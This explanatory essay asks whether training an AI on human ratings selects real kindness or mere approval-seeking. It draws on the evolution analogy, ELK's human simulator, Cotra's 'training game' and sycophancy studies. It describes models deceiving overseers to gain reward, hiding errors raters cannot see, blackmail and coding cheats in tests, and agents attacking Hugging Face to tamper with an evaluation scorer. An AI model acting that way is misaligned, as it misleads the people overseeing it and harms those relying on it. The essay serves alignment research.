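Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, offers another explanation of why niceness may look easier to learn than it is. Skade quotes his 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, which describes a mistake some biologists made before 1966. They believed predators such as foxes would voluntarily limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, because groups that showed restraint would survive and send colonists to replace the groups that had died out. But a fox that limits its breeding leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours, and it turned out to be almost mathematically impossible for selection between groups to outweigh this disadvantage.

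Michael J. Wade later created the almost impossible conditions in a laboratory by repeatedly selecting insect populations for low numbers. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, which reduced the population without the insects evolving to breed less. According to Yudkowsky, the biologists had used their own minds to find a solution and then expected evolution to find the same one. Skade applies this to gradient descent, arguing that the intended solution may be the first one we think of, but that this gives no reason to think training will reach it first.

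In the AXRP interview, Pope drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of experiment. He argued that when people think of noble restraint first, it is because their ideas already lean towards human values. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people imagine firefighters rescuing her, not an explosion that throws out her body. A network that learns to predict human plans should pick up the same leaning. Skade accepts that current language models seem to have inherited a human-like order of search, but suspects that this will matter less as reinforcement learning continues and as systems become more capable than people.

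Pope and Skade could both be right, because a trained model searches over plans while gradient descent searches over weights. An assistant might generate only kind plans because its training text was full of them. Gradient descent could still strengthen an unkind reason for choosing between those plans if choosing that way led to high ratings.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the results of gradient descent will be as hard to predict as those of evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception and love ice cream. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's conclusion that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

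Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, wrote the essay in reply to people who say their work will destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network, so they expect developers to get something much closer to what they train for.

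In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope gave several reasons for comparing AI training to learning within a human lifetime rather than to evolution. Such learning changes the brain directly, as gradient descent changes a network. Researchers can also observe billions of human learners today, in varied circumstances, whereas the human species evolved only once. Pope originally gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about how training shapes values, and evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

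His most relevant reason is that no early human had a concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could never select for people who valued it. By contrast, a base model has some concept of kindness before fine-tuning begins. The reuse argument depends on the concept already existing, so the outcome of human evolution is weak evidence about whether reuse works.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that each brain learns with almost no supervision from evolution. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution adjusts the genes once per generation. None of those brain updates referred to genetic fitness. To repeat the failure, developers would have to give an inner learning process billions of times more optimisation than their own training, using rewards that made no reference to what the developers wanted.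 Pope thinks no sane developer would do this.

It is also unclear whether evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that it succeeded by its own measure, because intelligence greatly increased the human population. A participant in the discussion of *the evolution argument sucks* noted that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so the result can be described as success or failure. An AI as loosely attached to kindness as people are to reproduction might behave pleasantly for a long time and still do terrible things when it had other options.

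In *The Standard Analogy*, another dialogue, Simplicia objects that the pessimists never allow anyone to say "we train for X and get X", even though developers constantly train networks for very specific tasks. The objection is fair against an argument that treats evolution as the only precedent. But gradient descent also adjusted every weight of the agent in the coin game, and the agent still learned to move right. Direct control over the weights doesn't determine which goal a network learns when the training data fit more than one.

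### Does today's behaviour count as evidence?

The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists cases they take as signs of alien drives. The cases include models that blackmailed people or chose to let someone die in test scenarios, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, chatbots that became extremely flattering or drove users to delusion, and one that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and they also consider it rare. In November 2025 they wrote that people seldom if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone.

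If they are right that the drives are human, the reuse argument gains some support, because fine-tuning seems to select from patterns that pretraining supplied. But the patterns in these cases include blackmail and flattery. A model trained on human text learns to predict cruel people as well as kind ones. A commenter on the essay observed that even a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human preferences could be disastrous.

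Yudkowsky and Soares, like Carlsmith, regard what a chatbot was trained to say, including its friendliness, as weak evidence about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence. The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, because we trust the coworker based on what we know about how people with brains like ours usually behave. To trust a new type of mind in the same way, we would first have to establish that its kind behaviour usually comes from kind motives.

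### Dogs and children

Selective breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does, because breeders choose both the environment and the traits they reward. Dogs are an encouraging example. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent also has advantages over breeding, because it calculates how to change every weight instead of waiting for useful mutations, and it can build detailed concepts that would be very hard to breed into a genome.

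Even so, a well-bred dog would not necessarily be safe if it became superintelligent. It might replace humanity with ideal owners who never tired of playing with it, because it had learned to love something that resembled its breeders so closely during breeding that nothing in its history distinguished the two.

Optimists also use children as an example. Barnett and colleagues say that a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree. This shows that upbringing can determine which values a learner with a human brain acquires, but a learner with a different inductive bias might acquire different values from the same upbringing.

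Some shard theorists have claimed that parents succeed because they understand their children's inductive biases. For example, when a boy scowls as he agrees to clean his room, his father can predict that he will comply while he can earn snacks, but will stop once his parents have less control over him. A sceptic found the general claim comical, because parents pass on half their genes and raise their children in surroundings like the ones they grew up in, and children pick up most values without deliberate teaching. The sceptic guessed that paying parents to instil a love of the piano might raise the share of children who love it from 3% to 35%. A defender of the claim conceded that deliberate parenting is probably not the main factor, but pointed out that AI developers also control the rewards, which genes largely fix in a child.

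Developers' control over what they reward could be an advantage. Human brains often reward people for bullying, lying and cheating, and developers need not reward an AI for any of these on purpose. But developers have much less experience to draw on when judging how a network will generalise than parents, who can interpret a child's scowl because they were once children themselves.

Humans are also an imperfect standard, since people who are kind to each other often treat animals badly, and an AI might treat us as we treat animals. One reply is to estimate, in bits, how much selection it would take to find a person nice enough to be trusted with great power. It would take about 10 bits if one person in 1,000 is that nice, and about 30 if only one in a billion is. So a learning process that worked as human learning does might need only modest changes to produce that niceness. The calculation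 doesn't measure how far a neural network's learning is from a human's.

### When rival concepts are equally cheap

If niceness takes 20 bits to specify because all the features are equally accessible, then so do flattery, reputation and, most importantly, approval. Reuse alone therefore does not favour niceness over these alternatives.

Skade works through an example about honesty, in which a chatbot's critic predicts the human's reward from the chatbot's internal thoughts. To favour honesty, the critic needs a comparison between what the chatbot is about to write and what the chatbot believes. The chatbot probably already makes this comparison to help predict how the human will respond, so the critic could reuse it. But the chatbot probably also compares its text with what the human believes, and a critic that reuses that comparison favours telling people what they already think. The second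 comparison is about as simple as the first, and it predicts the reward better whenever the human is wrong.

Other forms of niceness may even be more complex than predicting approval. Skade takes "what the human wants" to mean what the person would like if they knew all the consequences of the AI's actions, which is harder to work out than whether they will like a piece of text. Skade acknowledges that the example is limited because the critic starts with no human-like tendencies. Current language models start from human reasoning, and Skade thinks this probably contributes a lot to their being mostly nice.

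Pope argued in the AXRP interview that wanting to be good in future is simple in a different sense. He said that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, and that the wish to be good stays the same across situations even though good actions vary. Filan replied that the wish to do what people will rate highly is just as constant.

When several concepts need about the same number of bits, small differences in that number matter a great deal. Suppose 15 other concepts fit all the same ratings as niceness, and each needs 20 bits. If every extra bit halves the weight a learner gives to a concept, niceness's share of the total weight depends on how many bits it needs, as follows.

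| Bits needed for niceness | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 16 | 52% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 24 | 0.4% |

A difference of four bits in either direction is tiny compared with the thousands of bits that reuse saves, but it determines whether niceness is the most likely result or a remote possibility. The arguments about evolution, dogs and children are all too imprecise to measure such a small difference.

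In real models, some features are surely more accessible than others. Pope mentioned research in which a model represented several versions of the same quantity at once, including a robust concept and shallower correlates of it, and the type of fine-tuning data determined which version the model used. Pretraining text could have a similar influence. If it often showed AI assistants acting out of kindness and rarely showed them seeking approval, kindness might become easier to select for that role than approval-seeking. Researchers can test this by changing the text.

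## Would training select a predictor of niceness or a predictor of approval?

With different pretraining text, selecting kindness might take a few bits less information than selecting approval, but the ratings could easily outweigh that advantage because overseers make mistakes. When they give a high rating to a reply that a kind person would have avoided, only an approval predictor gets the case right. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a mechanism that learns it will do better throughout training. Skade calls this the "niceness is not optimal" problem.

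### How honesty can lose to agreement

Skade's example of the chatbot and its critic shows how this selection could work. At first the critic relies on crude signs, such as whether the user seems likely to answer with a word like "great". Later it may develop an honesty circuit, which lowers the score of any text that conflicts with what the chatbot believes. This improves its predictions, because people give low rewards for falsehoods they notice.

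A rival circuit compares the text with what the person believes. The two circuits make the same predictions until the person is wrong about something:

| What the chatbot writes | What the person thinks of it | Honesty circuit predicts | Rival circuit predicts | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | High | High | High |
| False | False | Low | Low | Low |
| False | True | Low | High | High |
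| True | False | High | Low | Low |

In the last two rows, the honesty circuit makes the wrong prediction, so the next update weakens it. The rival circuit is right every time. Skade concludes that the rival will displace the honesty circuit, or that the honesty circuit may never form.

Skade acknowledges that a real critic would probably not contain such tidy circuits. Even perfect judgements of honesty wouldn't solve the problem, because a more capable system could model people in enough detail to predict what would get them to give a reward, whether or not it was kind.

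### A translator and a simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an earlier form of this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI carries out the series whose forecast people like best. But the picture could look fine because someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor would need to represent the tampering to forecast the picture, so the paper's goal is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

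People can supply reliable training answers only for scenes they understand. A reporter could learn to give those answers by putting the predictor's own information about the diamond into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. A reporter could instead learn to work out what a person would conclude from watching the video, which would make it a human simulator. Both give the same answers about scenes people understand. But when a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

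If the people who write the training answers make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and ask whether anything could favour the direct translator when the answers are perfect and the two reporters have the same loss. They consider adding penalties that depend on how a reporter works.

One proposal is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator seems to need only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But a larger predictor may need a longer dictionary. The entry for the number of people in a room is fairly short if the predictor represents solid objects, but longer if it represents molecules, atoms or fields. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so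 the direct translator could eventually become more complex than the human simulator.

Penalising computation might work better. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reason about the whole video as a person would, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Yet a predictor with 10¹³ internal variables might store the answer across so many of them that looking it up takes more computation than simulating a person. Harder training questions would increase the computation needed for simulation, but neither reporter could answer some of them, such as those that require reading an encrypted message, so these wouldn't distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection less conclusive than the one about complexity, and think a clever choice of questions might still give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

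They also suggest comparing answers across similar scenes. If a reporter mentions tampering only when a person could have spotted it, the pattern might expose a human simulator. But a human simulator could learn to keep its stories consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up that reviews later proposals, describes another way a reporter could defeat some of those proposals. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

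These worst-case arguments show that each penalty could fail, but not whether it would in a typical network. However, the comparison with a human simulator looks less favourable to the direct translator in a language model, because the simulator could reuse what pretraining taught the model about people, as a niceness predictor could.

### Playing the training game

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, applies the argument to everything a model does, not just its answers to questions. She imagines a company that trains one very capable model with human feedback on many kinds of task and takes only the obvious precautions. The model learns enough about machine learning and human psychology to understand how its overseers reward it. It can then get the most reward by always looking safe and helpful, and by going against what the overseers want whenever doing so is rewarded more.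 Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

Her argument depends on mistakes that overseers share. If the Catholic Church had trained the model in the 1400s, the model would have earned more reward by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. Today's overseers probably share some mistakes too. For example, people tend to give too little attention to rare disasters, so a model that runs a supply chain could earn reward for improving daily efficiency while making a severe shortage more likely.

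Cotra argues that straightforward honesty can at best earn as much reward as this strategy, and only if training never includes a situation in which the model could see that deception would earn more. Some people have suggested to her that honesty is so simple or natural that training would produce it even if it earned less reward. She answers that gradient descent surely has weaknesses, but probably not the particular ones that would suit us.

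In the *Appendices* to the essay, she describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a pretrained model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. She would want many such predictions to succeed in different areas. The experiments by Shah and colleagues provide part of this evidence. Their networks had no pretraining, but they relied on a simple feature instead of more accurate complex ones. To select a niceness predictor, training would similarly have to favour it over an approval predictor that scores higher.

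### What 300 mistakes are worth

An example shows how much easier to learn the niceness predictor would have to be. Suppose the overseers of the paperwork assistant compare 10,000 pairs of replies, and a network learns to predict which reply they prefer. In 3% of the pairs they prefer the less kind reply, always because they haven't seen the records behind a summary.

A niceness predictor can learn that the overseers choose the kinder reply 97% of the time, but it can't tell when they won't. It therefore gives the kinder reply a probability of 0.97 in every comparison. The loss, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to the actual choice. This is 0.044 bits when the overseers choose the kinder reply and 5.06 bits when they don't, so the average loss is

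0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.194 bits per comparison.

Over 10,000 comparisons, the niceness predictor loses about 1,940 bits. An approval predictor that correctly predicts all 300 mistakes loses none. If each extra bit of description halves a mechanism's weight, the approval predictor ends up with more weight unless it takes over 1,940 more bits to specify than the niceness predictor.

Listing which 300 of the 10,000 comparisons went wrong would also take about 1,940 bits. The approval predictor therefore wins if describing the pattern in the mistakes takes fewer bits than that. A rule like "overseers don't mind omissions they can't see" would probably be much shorter, at least for a network that already represents what the overseers can see.

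The advantage shrinks when overseers make fewer mistakes, but it takes very few to matter:

| Predictable mistakes in 10,000 comparisons | Extra loss of the niceness predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 bits |
| 10 | 114 bits |
| 100 | 808 bits |
| 300 | 1,944 bits |
| 1,000 | 4,690 bits |

In the earlier example with 15 rival concepts, a difference of four bits was enough to determine whether niceness was likely. Here, a single predictable mistake makes a difference of 15 bits. More ratings of the same quality would put the niceness predictor further behind, by about 194,000 bits after a million comparisons with a 3% error rate.

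Random mistakes have no such effect. If the overseers press the wrong button in 3% of comparisons, for no reason the network could detect, the approval predictor can't predict the mistakes either. Both mechanisms lose about 1,940 bits, so the simpler one has the advantage. If half of the 300 mistakes are predictable and half are random, the approval predictor loses about 820 fewer bits than the niceness predictor.

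The network can learn an overseer's mistakes only if it can predict them from the text it sees. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that people who rate under sustained strain may reward different things than they would otherwise. If a tired overseer rates carelessly at the end of a shift, the mistakes are effectively random given that text, even though tiredness caused them. But the network can learn a consistent preference for short replies among tired overseers.

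Training may also produce something between the two mechanisms. Suppose a niceness predictor acquires one exception, "leave out losses that the overseer can't see", which corrects 250 of the 300 mistakes. The exception saves about 1,490 bits, far more than the 50 bits needed to describe it. The resulting assistant would treat people kindly in nearly every situation but would still hide the missed refund.

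### When a slight preference becomes a habit

The calculation describes a network that predicts ratings, but an assistant also has to choose what to write. Suppose overseers choosing between a flattering reply and an honest one pick the flattering reply 30% of the time. Accounting for this makes an approval predictor more accurate, but it still predicts a higher rating for the honest reply, so it chooses that reply, as a niceness predictor would. The two behave differently only when overseers are more likely than not to prefer the worse reply.

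In those cases, reinforcement learning can greatly magnify the mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In RLHF, a reward model first learns to predict people's comparisons of replies and then supplies the rewards. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter people when they need to hear something else. Shapira and colleagues find that, to a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if replies that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than replies that don't.

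Standard formulas show how large the effect could be. In the usual reward model, the gap between the rewards of two replies is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people prefer the reply that agrees with them 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(gap/β), which is about 58 if β is 0.1. A model that originally agreed 30% of the time would then agree 96% of the time.

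This assumes that the replies are otherwise equally good and that training reaches the optimum, but it shows how a slight preference among overseers could become a strong habit in a model. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop sycophancy from increasing.

### Do people's ratings favour agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for predictable mistakes in three large collections of human comparisons. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if it was inappropriate, since a model should agree with a user who is right. A language model graded how strongly each reply agreed with the user, and its grades matched human experts' judgements on about 92% of test items.

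| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from paid workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, from users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People chose the reply that agreed more with the user only slightly more often than the other reply. Compared with guessing, knowing only which reply agreed more would save a learner about 110 bits over 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and about 5 bits over 10,000 from Community Alignment. Some of this saving comes from cases where the user was right, which a niceness predictor would also predict correctly. Both figures are far below 1,940 bits, though an approval predictor could also learn other patterns.

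The difference between the collections was larger when users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, they slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. The collections differ in their questions, participants and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't say which of these mattered most. But the way developers collect ratings evidently affects how much an approval predictor could gain.

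Reward models also make predictable mistakes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct preference in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. An assistant could predict many of these mistakes from a phrase like "I think the answer is".

Developers can also introduce mistakes through written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rewards from an automated judge. Some of the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, which the researchers chose because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played down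 the same values.

### Sycophancy without an approval predictor

Many finished assistants are sycophantic, but this may not be because ratings selected an approval predictor. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models through training and gave each three tests of sycophancy. The models first learned to imitate example replies and later learned from comparisons. After the imitation stage, every score was at least 92% of its level after the comparison stage. Training on comparisons raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

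One test measured how far a model protects a user's self-image at the expense of frank advice. SmolLM3 scored 41.2% as a base model, 76.6% after training on imitation and 74.2% after training on comparisons. A model that imitates agreeable writers can be sycophantic without predicting anyone's approval. But the models tested had only three to eight billion weights, and the result may not hold for models that go through much more reinforcement learning.

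Sycophancy can arise without any error by a human overseer, even from comparisons that have nothing to do with agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this effect to an interaction between the training method and the choice of model that generates the data. In the tests, the model answered a factual question correctly and the user then challenged the answer, sometimes only by demanding that the model admit its mistake.

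An approval predictor should adapt to the person it is dealing with, whereas a simple habit of agreeing need not. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 6.97 percentage points more often on average. An earlier conversation with a different person also increased agreement, while a long impersonal text slightly reduced it. So at least part of the effect seems to be a general response to personal context rather than a prediction of what the particular user wanted to hear.

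### Finding loopholes and wanting reward

Reward hacking means earning reward in ways that developers did not intend. A typical example is a model that is asked to write a program but instead writes the expected test answers into its code. Turner describes reward hacking as common in recent models, and in his experience Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) cut corners more than any other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

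A niceness predictor would be unlikely to behave like this, but the behaviour doesn't show that a model values reward for its own sake. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that reinforcement learning produces agents with that value. An agent that earns reward for eating pizza may come to want pizza, just as the baby came to value juice. It is a reward optimiser only if it reliably gives up pizza when it can get reward instead.

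In a later post on his website, Turner says that people use "reward hacking" for two things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the test answers into a program. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal as an end in itself. He thinks nearly all the cases seen so far are specification gaming. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude rewrote it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

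The experiment is good evidence that this model rarely tampered with its reward when it could, but it provides little evidence about approval predictors. An approval predictor can leave the reward function alone and still omit the missed refund because it predicts a better rating. Turner acknowledges that there are no experimental data on reward optimisation without tampering, because researchers can't reliably test why a model chose an action. A model that writes that it wants a high reward may only mean that it wants to do well, or may be repeating its pretraining text. The same caution applies to the reasons OpenAI's agents gave.

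Researchers could test this by changing what the overseers reward and telling the model about the change. Suppose they tell the paperwork assistant that overseers now check every record. It should start reporting missed refunds if it predicts approval, but keep leaving them out if it does so from a fixed habit. If it predicts niceness, it should have reported them all along. The result could be misleading if the assistant treats the announcement as an instruction to be more thorough.

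Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser unless developers deliberately aim for one, though he considers a reward optimiser more likely than he did in 2022. Training data contains many descriptions of clever AIs that pursue reward, and models may come to behave like them. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. A further objection to his original argument is that even if training only strengthens successful computations, one of those computations could be an internal search for whatever will earn the most reward.

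### Can developers narrow the gap?

Better feedback reduces the approval predictor's advantage. If overseers cut their predictable mistakes from 300 to 10 in every 10,000, the niceness predictor's extra loss falls from 1,944 bits to 114, which a moderate advantage in simplicity could offset. Skade mentions scalable oversight, in which other AI systems help people judge a model's work. Cotra suggests training overseers to resist manipulation and telling them to reward honest procedures rather than good results. For the paperwork assistant, overseers might check whether it compared its summary with the records and mentioned every discrepancy.

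Developers could also have better-informed people judge how a model treats less-informed ones. In an example Cotra calls a caricature, the model talks to 8-year-olds while 11-year-olds rate its honesty, then talks to the 11-year-olds while 14-year-olds rate it, and so on. The model might learn that someone wiser is always checking. But Cotra expects a capable model to infer that the series of overseers has to end, and to act as if the best ones available were always watching. It would then be honest about everything those people could check, but could still exploit the mistakes they share.

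A varied group of overseers might also help. If some favour conservative answers and others liberal ones, and the model can't tell who will rate a reply, their biases become random noise, which gives an approval predictor no advantage. Cotra replies that a capable model would look for clues about who is rating it, and that nearly everyone shares some weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery. She also worries that a more varied training distribution would give the model more practice at working out what each situation rewards.

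### Might approval come too late?

A model could learn good values before it can predict its overseers' mistakes. Early in training it would be bad at deception, so overseers would catch it and give it low ratings. It might then develop a lasting aversion to dishonest tricks. Similarly, most adults who learned as children not to steal don't keep looking for chances to steal without getting caught.

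The worked example gives this idea some support. After 100 comparisons with a 3% rate of predictable mistakes, a niceness predictor has lost only about 19 bits. If its description is 100 bits shorter than the approval predictor's, it stays ahead for roughly the first 500 comparisons. After that, the outcome depends on whether an established mechanism can persist when another one scores better.

Cotra doubts that it can. The model might learn a different lesson early on, such as "be curious", and even a real aversion to deception might not last if deception kept earning more reward. A pretrained model is also not much like a child, because it has read about reinforcement learning before being trained with it, so it may aim for reward almost immediately.

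Turner has withdrawn an argument for a similar reason. In 2022, he argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in reinforcement learning, when the system would not yet know what reward was. He now accepts that language models already know what reward is by then, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. But they already have a concept of kindness too, and knowing what reward is doesn't mean they base their early choices on it.

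Skade suggests two ways to keep a critic from valuing reward. Developers could try to prevent the AI from learning about reward, its training or its overseers, though this would be hard with a base model already trained on text about all three. Or they could teach the critic good values early and stop training it before it learns to value reward directly. The second approach would require developers to know when the good values were in place. They couldn't judge this from high ratings, because an approval predictor would earn those too.

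## Would a trained planner keep to the kinds of plans it was trained on?

An assistant that aims at high ratings may do little harm if it never generates harmful plans for getting them. If a network trained on human text generates its plans, most of them will be things people ordinarily do. The planner in the paperwork example relied on this protection.

### Plans that never come up

In their dialogue, Soares and Fernandez touched on whether this kind of reassurance still holds if developers "do something autogpt-ish", meaning run a language model as an agent. AutoGPT was an early program of this type. According to *On AutoGPT*, it used GPT-4 to generate tasks, put them in order and carry them out. It had internet access and a separate memory for tracking its progress, and it could correct itself and add tasks to its queue.

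One reader of the dialogue answered that agents need a separate analysis, but that a model which never thinks of killing humans should be less likely to produce plans that kill them. This is reasonable, but "never" is too strong for a language model, which gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability. If a harmful plan comes up once in a million samples, an agent that considers 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of generating it, and one that considers a million has a 63% chance. An agent that generates the plan will choose it if it has the highest score.

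The model also doesn't have to be a planner itself. *Agentic GPT simulations* points out that a model that only predicts the next word can still write a story whose characters pursue goals, so an agent program could end up acting on a simulated character's plans.

An agent may also have a reason to widen its search. Another participant in the discussion described reading extremely boring books because they might help him do something he really wanted to. Similarly, an agent that wants a result may look for unfamiliar options because the familiar ones aren't working. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they had reached a plan their developers had not intended.

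A planner might still stay near familiar plans, either because training produced this tendency without anyone intending it or because designers added a constraint.

### Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found evidence of such a tendency. They taught a language model with three billion weights three new tasks (maths, science questions and using software tools), with reinforcement learning in some runs and imitation of example answers in others. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success and did not penalise the models for changing.

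Both methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but imitation substantially lowered the model's scores on older, unrelated tests, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moved the model's policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance:

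KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing the output y, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and the sum runs over all outputs. The result is zero if training changed nothing, and large if the trained model often produces outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a base model is helping someone complete a form. It explains the form patiently in 6% of attempts and pressures the person into signing in 4%, and both approaches get the form completed. The other 90% of attempts fail. The reward depends only on whether the form gets completed. Of the policies that always succeed, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the base model drops the failures and keeps the successes in their old proportions, so it explains 60% of the time and applies pressure 40% of the time. Its divergence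 is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 nats, compared with 2.8 for always explaining and 3.2 for always applying pressure.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to this closest policy. This happens because the model learns from its own outputs. At each step it produces answers it was already fairly likely to give, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Imitation can move the model towards someone else's answers, however unlikely it was to give them.

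Another experiment supports this explanation. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers kept it about as close to the starting model as ordinary reinforcement learning did. Training it on fixed examples moved it much further away, even though that method, like reinforcement learning, also learned from wrong answers.

The tendency preserves whatever the base model did, kind or unkind. In the form-filling example, patience was one and a half times as common as pressure both before and after training. If pretraining has made kind behaviour much more common than equally rewarded alternatives, it should stay more common. But if pressure earns even slightly more reward than patience, the proof no longer guarantees that patience will stay more common.

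Small changes in output also don't guarantee small changes in mechanism. In a simple experiment with images of digits, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much a network forgot, while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 96% figure, but the corresponding figure for language models was 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, and their tests covered skills and knowledge, not motives.

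### New abilities, or old ones made more likely?

If reinforcement learning can only make existing behaviour more likely, developers could look for harmful plans in the base model before this training starts. Researchers have studied whether reinforcement learning is limited in this way, using maths and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a high k reveals abilities that a model rarely shows.

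The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem on a set of maths problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. In another experiment, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

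The base models don't seem to have succeeded by lucky guessing. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that this training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but lose some others. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

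*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance, with more questions losing a verified solution than gaining one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but the paper also reports that longer training produced a modest real improvement in reasoning.

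In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion weights through training on school maths. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The range of problems it could solve also grew slightly, with the share solved within 256 attempts rising from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still think training mainly brought out existing knowledge, since the model could solve nearly all the problems beforehand. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these classifiers became no more accurate as the model's training went on.

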